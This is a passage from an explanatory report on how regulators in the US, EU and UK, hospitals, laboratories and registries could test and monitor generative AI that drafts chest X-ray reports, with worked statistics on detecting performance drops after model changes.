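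The paper would also allow a language model to grade the answers, provided it is as independent of the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer as a human grader would have to be. That would make large tests affordable. But models from independent companies may share training data and misread the same phrase in the same way, so people would still need to check a sample.

Lenz argues that benchmarking and confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already perform. She also notes that pass marks normally follow from a device's design requirements, and that the paper does not explain how to write those requirements for software with open-ended outputs.

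#### Master files for foundation models

Many manufacturers know little about the foundation model inside their product. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency. The agency would consult this information when reviewing a device built on the model. The file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results by patient group and commitments to announce updates.

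The filing would not authorize the model for medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product works. Hospitals would not be able to read the filing. The larger problem is persuading developers to take part, because they have what the FDA calls a "limited incentive to disclose". A manufacturer with a large contract might be able to insist, but a small one probably could not.

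#### Less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring

In its most consequential proposal, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely once it is on sale. Monitoring could mean repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance.

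Innolitics strongly favours this and says it has argued for it since 2024. It reasons that a premarket study tests one version on one population months before launch, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The firm would benefit from cheaper routes to market, but its point about the limits of premarket studies is sound. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* reports that the FDA made a similar point in an earlier request for comments, saying that static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions.

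Monitoring after launch is a poor way to measure rare and dangerous errors, because a random sample of reports contains few patients with the relevant condition. A manufacturer can gather such cases from archives and test the system on them before launch, when a missed finding harms nobody. Relying on monitoring makes more sense for common errors that radiologists readily notice.

The FDA would also have to overcome its own doubts about monitoring, whose limits it cited in its refusal four months earlier. Lenz notes that the agency's device centre has said postmarket data could fill gaps in premarket evidence, but has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

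### Competing comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments by late 2026, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Business groups mainly want predictable rules. In its letter of 19 October, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the general idea of the grid but warns against turning it into a "de facto new classification system". It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two manufacturers could describe similar products differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around categories instead of risks.

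The Chamber also objects to the word "competency". It wants manufacturers to show how well a device performs specific tasks, where it is unreliable and what remains uncertain, without implying that the device has human-like competence. The Chamber is a commercial lobby asking for a narrower test, but the request is sensible for image-reading models, because good results for pneumonia are little evidence that a model can recognize a collapsed lung.

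The Chamber says that the FDA should consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before it affects care. That is fair if the manufacturer has measured how many errors the reviewer catches. Without that measurement, a product could receive too low a risk rating simply because a radiologist reviews its output.

Provider groups are more concerned about who is responsible for safety and performance. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want the FDA to hold developers responsible, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The disagreement over new rules predates the August paper. In January 2025, the industry association AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market, according to *Stakeholders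 disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025).

Formal guidance may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance much later. Meanwhile, it set policy through individual decisions, including those on the first change control plans in 2020, which Congress had not yet expressly authorized. The terms on which the FDA authorizes the first report-drafting system could therefore be more informative than any document it publishes beforehand.

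### The European Union

In the European Union, software that drafts reports has to comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a resulting decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in the patient's health, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. For all three classes, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organization that a member state has designated to assess products, before it can apply the CE mark.

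The regulation requires software to perform repeatably and reliably for its intended purpose. The manufacturer must evaluate clinical evidence, monitor the device after sale and report serious incidents. Monitoring is a general legal duty in Europe, whereas the FDA only recommends a monitoring plan for many devices. But the regulation does not specify a flip rate or require a test with blank images, so the testing depends largely on what the notified body asks to see.

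The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI devices that need a notified body's assessment:

- **Logging:** the system must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation.
- **Accuracy:** the manufacturer must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The Act sets no number.
- **Robustness:** the system must cope with errors and inconsistencies in its inputs, and resist attempts to manipulate it.
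- **Human oversight:** the design must let people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

The Act's logging duty may not preserve enough evidence for a later review. Providers and users must keep logs for at least six months unless other laws require more. A hospital that kept only the legal minimum could delete the log of a report the system drafted in March before a reviewer opens the case in late September. The Act also does not list the prompt, the model version or the radiologist's edits among the items a medical device must record.

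Similarly, a warning about automation bias could help satisfy the oversight duty, but it does not show how many wrong drafts radiologists catch.

The Act has a rough counterpart to the American plan for updates. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the manufacturer specified at the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification. The FDA's master file is voluntary, but since August 2025 the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them, except for some open models.

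The 2024 text of the EU AI Act applies the high-risk duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed changing the Medical Device Regulation so that most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Both proposals went to the European Parliament and the member states. A manufacturer therefore has to check the current consolidated versions of both laws before relying on the 2027 date or the four duties above.

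### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates generative AI devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which have no separate category for them. In March 2023, the agency wrote that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims. A model built or adapted for a medical purpose probably is one.

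The older British classification rules put some software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can declare conformity themselves. The MHRA has said it intends to move much of this software into higher classes. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work out how to produce evidence for new AI devices. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Neither the programme nor the commission replaces the legal requirements for placing a device on the market.

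### Which failures the rules cover

The table compares the earlier tests with American and European requirements. "General duty" means a binding rule covers the failure in broad terms without naming a test. "Idea" means the failure appears only in the FDA's discussion paper. Entries for the AI Act depend on whether and when its high-risk duties apply to medical devices.

| Failure or need | United States | European Union |
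|---|---|---|
| Answer does not depend on the image | General duty to validate; no specific test | General duty to validate; no specific test |
| Missing or corrupt image | Recommendation to explain the effect of lost inputs and monitor for corrupt data | AI Act duty to cope with faulty inputs |
| Poor image | Recommendation to examine rejected images | AI Act duty to cope with faulty inputs |
| Missed or invented finding | General duty; recommendation to report sensitivity and specificity | General duty; AI Act duty to state accuracy |
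| Wrong side | General duty; no specific test | General duty; no specific test |
| Answer changes with the wording | Recommendation on repeatability where feasible; idea of testing rephrased questions | Binding duty of repeatability; no specific test |
| Worse results at a new hospital | Recommendation to test at several separate sites | AI Act duty to use data suited to the setting |
| Worse results in a patient group | Recommendation to report subgroups | AI Act duty to examine data for bias |
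| Misplaced confidence | Recommendation to describe uncertainty; idea of a separate benchmark | No specific test |
| Tampered input | Binding cybersecurity rules for connected devices; idea of testing hidden instructions | Binding security duties, with more detail in the AI Act |
| Radiologist accepts a wrong draft | Recommendation to run a reader study | AI Act duty to design for oversight |
| Record of a single answer | No general duty to store every input and output | AI Act duty to keep event logs |
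| Failure after an update | Binding control of design changes, with a new submission or PCCP for significant ones | Binding change control, with the notified body's approval for significant changes |

British law contains general duties of validation and repeatability, but likewise names none of these tests.

If a manufacturer's risk analysis shows that a report-drafting model could put a pneumothorax on the wrong side, the manufacturer has to control that risk, even though regulators require no specific test for it. The lack of a required test matters more to buyers, because two authorized products may have undergone very different tests. A hospital cannot infer from a clearance or a CE mark that anyone has tested the product with swapped images, so it has to ask the manufacturer for the results.

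## Who should verify each failure, before use and after every change

A manufacturer that shares its image-swap results is reporting on its own product, and the hospital receiving them may lack the cases or staff to repeat the test. Other organizations could check the results, but each also lacks something needed to do so. The table compares six possible verifiers for a product that drafts chest X-ray reports.

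| Verifier | Access to the model | Access to local data | Skill | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Full, except perhaps for the foundation model | Only what hospitals share | High on the product | Low | High, but spread over all customers |
| Foundation-model supplier | Full for its own model | None | High in AI, often low in radiology | Low | Small for each product |
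| Regulator | Can demand documents | None | High, but spread over many products | High | Public money and fees |
| Hospital | Usually inputs and outputs only | Full | Very uneven | Fairly high before purchase, lower once staff depend on the product | High for a single site |
| Independent laboratory | Needs the manufacturer's consent | Only what hospitals supply | High if it employs radiologists | Depends on who pays | Shared by its customers |
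| Professional body | Outputs that members submit | Pooled from many members | High in radiology | Fairly high, though some members build products | Shared by members |

### What each verifier does best

The manufacturer should test first, because it can fix what it finds and hospitals then don't each have to collect the same rare cases. The provider groups that Vaidya describes also want developers to be responsible. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

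Manufacturers have less reason to look for failures that no buyer asks about. According to testimony published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), US law lets developers disclaim liability when they license tools to hospitals and doesn't require them to make any specific disclosures when they pitch those tools.

Only the foundation-model supplier can reliably tell when its model has changed and search the training data for images that appear in a test. But the supplier's tests do not cover the finished product, which has a different prompt, different image processing and often further training.

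A regulator can demand confidential evidence and keep a product off the market, but it mostly reviews tests that the manufacturer ran. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) notes that hospital-built models and generative assistants frequently fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. The article warns against removing a federal rule requiring developers of health-record software to publish a schedule for validation and updates.

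Only the hospital can test a model with its own machines, patients, requests and radiologists. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researcher Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable". Bergman cites a sepsis model from the health-record company Epic to show that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients.

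Many hospitals do not do this testing. University of Minnesota researchers analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models, for example to identify high-risk patients. Of those hospitals, 61% evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. In the 2024 survey, 71% reported checking all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias. These figures concern risk prediction rather than image reading, and a hospital that reported checking a model may have tested it on 50 patients or on 5,000.

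The hospitals that know least about a model seem the least likely to test it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to evaluate models locally, probably because building and testing take similar skills. Nearly four in five hospitals used models from their health-record vendor.

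Paying for oversight is a problem even for large hospitals. Brian Anderson, who leads the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), said in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

### The assurance laboratories that CHAI planned

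In late 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of laboratories that would test medical AI for hospitals. Anderson spoke of about 30 laboratories, spread across the country's regions and populations. CHAI worked with an accreditation board to draft rules for certifying them. The draft used ISO 17025, the main international standard for testing laboratories, and required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest.

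The plan's economics were never settled. At a meeting in October 2024, about 80 people from member organizations were still asking who the main customers would be, who would pay, and how poorer hospitals would get the results. The plan collapsed in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had expected clinicians to want testing before purchase, but found they wanted monitoring after installation.

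The plan also met political opposition. In October 2025, the deputy health secretary and the FDA commissioner accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and refused to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. They objected to CHAI's ties to the previous administration, while other critics objected to the influence of big technology companies. One startup told Fierce Healthcare that some young companies shared revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, an arrangement CHAI would have to explain if it certified testers.

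Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes a smaller version of the idea that did open. The software company BeeKeeperAI tests models in a secure environment on de-identified records from two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, starting with models for heart failure. The service cannot validate a model for a particular hospital. The American Heart Association is working with Dandelion Health on a similar laboratory for predictive models of heart disease.

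A laboratory would be better suited to running the tests that need rare cases. A small hospital that takes 5,000 chest X-rays a year, 1% of which show a pneumothorax, would need six years to collect the 299 cases needed to rule out a 1% miss rate. Ten such hospitals pooling their cases would need about seven months. A laboratory could also keep these X-rays unpublished and run the same image swaps on every product.

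Fees remain the main weakness, because a strict laboratory will lose business to a lenient one if manufacturers pay and can choose their laboratory. Groups of hospitals could pay instead, or manufacturers could pay a fixed fee in advance and agree to let the laboratory publish every result, including failures. The laboratory would also have to replace its test cases regularly, because manufacturers could gradually tune their products to a fixed set.

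The plan has ended, but evidence is still scarce. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, reports Anderson's view that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work. American states are setting up sandboxes, programmes for testing healthcare AI, which might supply some of that evidence.

### Certificates for hospitals

Most existing programmes examine the organization using the AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification in June 2026 that covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, the programme does not certify individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the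 first network to earn the certification.

The certification follows guidance that the Joint Commission and CHAI issued in September 2025. According to Katten's summary of it, *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a hospital should name who is responsible for monitoring, discuss the vendor's share of that work during contract negotiations, and validate its tools regularly.

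Other programmes have similar limits. URAC, another accreditor, examines how an organization manages AI, "not the commas or the coding in the tool", its president told Fierce Healthcare. The Consumer Technology Association's standard for predictive health AI excludes generative AI, and companies declare their own compliance.

The American College of Radiology's ARCH-AI programme comes closest to addressing image-reading models. It recognizes imaging facilities that attest to having certain safeguards. The college's *Site Attestation Information* lists these safeguards, which include a way to monitor each model and registration with the college's registry. The programme included 22 health systems with 965 facilities, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*.

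In May 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology approved detailed advice, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In the version that went to the council, practices should test each product on local images from a variety of machines, against measures agreed beforehand. An impartial group that excludes the product's manufacturer makes the decisions. Generative models need additional oversight, which may include review by an ethics board. The document is advisory and does not set a legal standard of care. It also leaves the choice of tests to the practice, so a hospital could follow it carefully without ever testing the model by swapping one X-ray for another.

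### What a registry can and cannot see

The college's registry, Assess-AI, compares a product's output with the radiologist's signed report. A language model extracts the findings from de-identified reports, and the registry counts how often these match the AI's output (American College of Radiology, 2026). A hospital can then investigate disagreements and compare its figures with those of other sites that use AI for the same task. The registry covers about a dozen uses, including detecting pneumothorax and free air in the abdomen.

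A national registry can detect patterns that no single hospital could see. One hospital with four extra misses in a month may suspect bad luck, but the same rise at 40 hospitals using the same version points to the product. According to the American College of Radiology, the registry also tracks whether a model's inputs stay stable over time, which could help reveal a change of equipment.

The method has a serious weakness for report drafters because the signed report began as the draft. Suppose 100 X-rays show a pneumothorax and the drafts mention 80. If radiologists add 16 of the missing 20, the signed reports contain 96, and the drafter appears to have caught 80 of 96, or 83%. If less careful radiologists add only 8, it appears to have caught 80 of 88, or 91%, so the drafter scores higher when radiologists miss more. A registry for drafters would therefore need some reports from radiologists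 who had not seen the draft, or diagnoses from later CT scans.

The college also offers a calculator that predicts a commercial product's errors from how common a disease is locally (American College of Radiology). It gives a small hospital an easy first estimate, but it can't replace a local test, because the product's sensitivity may be lower on that hospital's machines.

### Models that hospitals build for themselves

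When a hospital develops its own model, it is both the manufacturer and the local tester. Penn LDI reports that most academic medical centres believe FDA oversight applies only to firms that sell across state lines, and so consider the models they develop themselves exempt.

In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb proposed that Congress create a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, the framework would regulate these models without treating them as commercial devices. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

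There are good reasons to treat these centres differently. One team can examine the model, the local X-rays and the stored drafts together, and can correct a fault without waiting for a vendor. But that team also has an interest in the model's success. Northwestern's favourable results came from its own researchers reporting on its own model, so a separate framework would be much stronger if it required an outside test.

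Verification might work as it does for clinical laboratories. According to Penn LDI, Gary Weissman and co-authors favour oversight modelled on CLIA, the American rules for laboratories that test blood and other samples. Under CLIA, laboratories that run complex tests regularly analyse samples from an outside body, which checks their answers. Similarly, another medical centre could test a model that drafts X-ray reports by sending it X-rays whose diagnoses have been confirmed and grading the drafts.

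### Who should test what

The last column of the table below gives the status of the first test, then of the independent check. "Practice" means that regulators or professional bodies already require or recommend the assignment, at least in general terms, whether or not everyone follows it. "Proposal" means that the assignment rests on the arguments in this section.

| Failure mode | First tester | Independent checker | Evidence passed between them | Status |
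|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored image | Manufacturer | Laboratory with unpublished X-rays | Every answer before and after each swap, by finding | Proposal / proposal |
| Missing or wrong image | Manufacturer | Hospital, sending faulty files through its own systems | List of faults and the expected response to each | Practice / proposal |
| Missed urgent finding | Manufacturer | Laboratory with pooled cases | Cases caught and missed, by finding and machine | Practice / proposal |
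| Invented finding | Manufacturer | Hospital, in its acceptance test and edit log | False findings per 100 normal X-rays | Practice / practice |
| Wrong side | Manufacturer | Laboratory with pooled cases | Left-right errors for each finding | Proposal / proposal |
| Answer changes with the wording | Manufacturer | Hospital, using its own doctors' requests | Flip rates, with the rate for identical repeats | Proposal / proposal |
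| Worse results at a new site or in a patient group | Hospital | Registry | Results by version, machine, sex and age | Practice / practice |
| Misplaced confidence | Manufacturer | Laboratory with pooled cases | Error rate and share withheld at each threshold | Proposal / proposal |
| Tampered input | Manufacturer | Outside security testers | Attacks tried and their results | Practice / proposal |
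| Radiologist accepts a wrong draft | Manufacturer, in a reader study | Hospital, with wrong drafts from its silent trial | Share of wrong drafts that readers corrected | Practice / proposal |
| Unannounced change | Manufacturer, with notice from the foundation-model supplier | Hospital, rerunning archived X-rays | Version, date and change notes | Practice / proposal |

Only two of the eleven independent checks have a basis in current practice. Until laboratories that test drafters exist, a large hospital could do the other nine, provided it has no financial interest in the product. The checker should receive results for each case as well as averages, because averages don't show which X-rays the product gets wrong.

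A small hospital should still send faulty files through its systems and test the product on some of its own X-rays. The college's advice allows one person to fill several roles and regional partners to help, so a nearby hospital with the same machines and software version could share its results. If nobody can provide evidence that a dangerous failure has been checked for, the hospital should limit its use of the product or not buy it.

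The purchase contract is the best place to secure this evidence, because a hospital has far less bargaining power once its radiologists rely on the drafts. The contract can give the hospital the right to run its own tests, share the results with other hospitals, export its logs and receive notice before every update.

The radiologist is still responsible. The practice parameter places ultimate responsibility for care on practices and the physicians who use the AI, while the provider groups want developers to be accountable for the tools. Both positions can be right, because a radiologist can check a draft but cannot tell from it that the model has recently changed.

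### What a change can undo

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns that evidence for one version of a model does not automatically apply to a modified version. Further training can alter the whole network, so a model may improve on one task and get worse on another, as MedGemma 1.5 did. Every word of the draft depends on the prompt, so a new prompt can affect any part of it. A new X-ray machine may change the contrast, noise and sharpness of the images the model receives.

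Not every change requires every test.

| Change | What it can alter | What to repeat before patients are affected |
|---|---|---|
| New foundation model or further training | Anything | All tests, with the old and new versions side by side |
| New prompt | Findings mentioned, refusals, sensitivity to wording | Accuracy, faulty files, false premises, rewordings, and image swaps for urgent findings |
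| New temperature or confidence threshold | Stability and the share of answers withheld | Repeated runs, and refusals on valid and faulty images |
| New X-ray machine or image processing | Accuracy on its images | Local cases from that machine, poor images and image swaps |
| More history or old reports in the input | How far the text steers the draft | Conflicting and irrelevant text, and the text-only control |
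| New ward or patient group | Severity of disease and share of portable X-rays | Local cases and subgroup results |
| New screen layout | How many errors radiologists catch | Reader study with wrong drafts |
| Update to the surrounding software | Lost warnings or mismatched files | Faulty files and replay of stored cases |

The old and new versions should read the same X-rays so the tester can compare them case by case. Suppose the old version caught 180 of 200 pneumothoraces. The new one misses 22 of those but catches 6 that the old one missed, for a total of 164. If both versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The same totals from two separate groups of 200 patients would be weaker evidence, because equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time.

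A new version can also cause problems when the total number of missed findings stays the same. If it misses 15 pneumothoraces that the old version caught but catches 15 that the old version missed, its sensitivity is unchanged. But radiologists who have learned where the old drafts were weak will now look for the wrong errors. The practice parameter recommends additional training for users after each new version, and the list of changed cases would be good material for that training.

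New machines are harder to test because the hospital has no archive of their images. If a new machine takes 500 chest X-rays a month and 1% show a pneumothorax, collecting 184 cases takes about three years. The hospital can ask the manufacturer for results from the same model at other sites, and test the software on common findings such as effusions in a short silent trial. Medical physicists can compare the image quality with that of the old machine. Until the results are adequate, the software should withhold drafts for images from the new machine.

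### Monitoring when the diagnosis arrives late

Radiology departments already check their scanners with a *phantom*, a test object whose correct image they know. In a commentary on quality assurance, Mahmood and colleagues recommend similar checks for medical AI, with acceptance tests before use and continuous quality control afterwards. For a drafter, the equivalent of a phantom is a fixed set of archived X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. The hospital reruns the drafter on this set every week, and any change in the results must come from the model or the software around it.

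The hospital has to monitor current cases to detect a change in patients or machines, because the fixed set cannot show one. The true diagnoses in these cases may take days or months to emerge. For some patients, a CT scan taken within a day or two of the X-ray gives an early answer. These patients are sicker than average, so their results are more useful for spotting a trend than for measuring overall sensitivity.

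When a later diagnosis reveals a miss, the hospital should count it in the month of the X-ray, not the month of the discovery. To compare months fairly, it should also give each the same follow-up time, for example by counting only misses found within 60 days of the X-ray. Otherwise, the latest month will look too good, because some of its misses have not been found yet.

Suppose a hospital drafts reports on 2,500 chest X-rays a month, 25 of which show a pneumothorax. On 1 May the foundation-model supplier changes the model without notice, and the drafter's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. Its specificity stays at 98%, and radiologists still catch 80% of the omissions. The number of pneumothoraces omitted from the drafts rises from 2.5 to 7.5 a month, and the number radiologists add rises from two to six.

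| Signal | Expected before | Expected after | Alarm level | False alarms per month | Chance of an alarm in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothoraces caught in a fixed set of 200 | 180 | 140 | Below 170 | Very rare | Nearly certain |
| Pneumothoraces that radiologists add to drafts | 2 | 6 | 6 or more | 1.7% | 55% |
| Signed reports that omit one | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 or more | 1.4% | 19% |
| Drafts that mention one | 72 | 67 | 55 or fewer | 2.2% | 8% |

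(The last three rows use the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. The third row assumes that every omission comes to light.)

The fixed set would probably expose the change within a week. The edit log is the best of the other signals, with a 91% chance of raising at least one alarm within three months. During those three months, about three additional patients would have a signed report that omits their pneumothorax. Counting the drafts that mention a pneumothorax is almost useless here, because most of them are false positives, and the number of false positives did not change.

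If radiologists caught only 40% of the omissions, they would add a missing pneumothorax to one draft a month before the change and to three a month after it. With the alarm set at four additions a month, the chance of noticing the increase in May would fall to 35%, and the change would harm three additional patients a month instead of one. The edit log is therefore least effective where radiologists rely most on the drafts.

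If a new portable machine had caused the same fall in sensitivity, the model would still have scored 180 of 200 on the fixed set. The hospital needs both kinds of monitoring, but it should track only a few signals, because false alarms add up across signals as they do across patient groups in a test.

### Suspending the system and reporting incidents

As during the limited launch, staff should switch the drafter off at once if a draft appears under the wrong patient. They should do the same if they find an unapproved model version, a gap in the audit record, or a fall below the limit on the fixed set that a second run confirms. A single alarm from the edit log is weaker evidence, so staff should review the cases within a few days and suspend the drafter if they find a real decline.

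The practice parameter advises practices to decide in advance who may take a product offline. It suggests specific criteria for stopping its use in children, such as repeated misrouting of their examinations. The radiologist on duty should be able to suspend the drafter without asking a committee, but restarting it should require the committee's approval. The department also needs a way to work without the drafter, such as the usual blank template.

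The safety of a partial suspension depends on how the software handles it. Blocking drafts from one faulty machine is simple. But if the software merely deletes every sentence about pneumothorax, a radiologist may take the omission to mean that the lungs are fully expanded. The software would have to add a plain statement to the draft that pneumothorax was not assessed.

After a suspension, the hospital should find the last date on which the system passed its checks and have radiologists reread the X-rays taken since then, starting with those where a dangerous miss is most likely. The hospital in the example would have to reread up to about 580 X-rays if it reran the fixed set weekly, or up to 2,500 if it did so monthly.

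The practice parameter also recommends assessing whether possible safety events call for *medical device reporting*, the US system for notifying the FDA and manufacturers of harm and malfunctions. Hospitals should also tell the manufacturer about near misses, such as a wrong-side draft that the radiologist corrected, because the same model may produce the same error elsewhere. Their report should include the relevant parts of the audit record and the final diagnosis, with a de-identified image if privacy rules allow. The Joint Commission and CHAI also encourage voluntary, blinded reports so that other hospitals can learn from an incident.

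Before restarting the drafter, the hospital should repeat the tests that the fault or its repair could have affected. It should also test the failed cases, but keep them out of the fixed test set until it has measured a new baseline.
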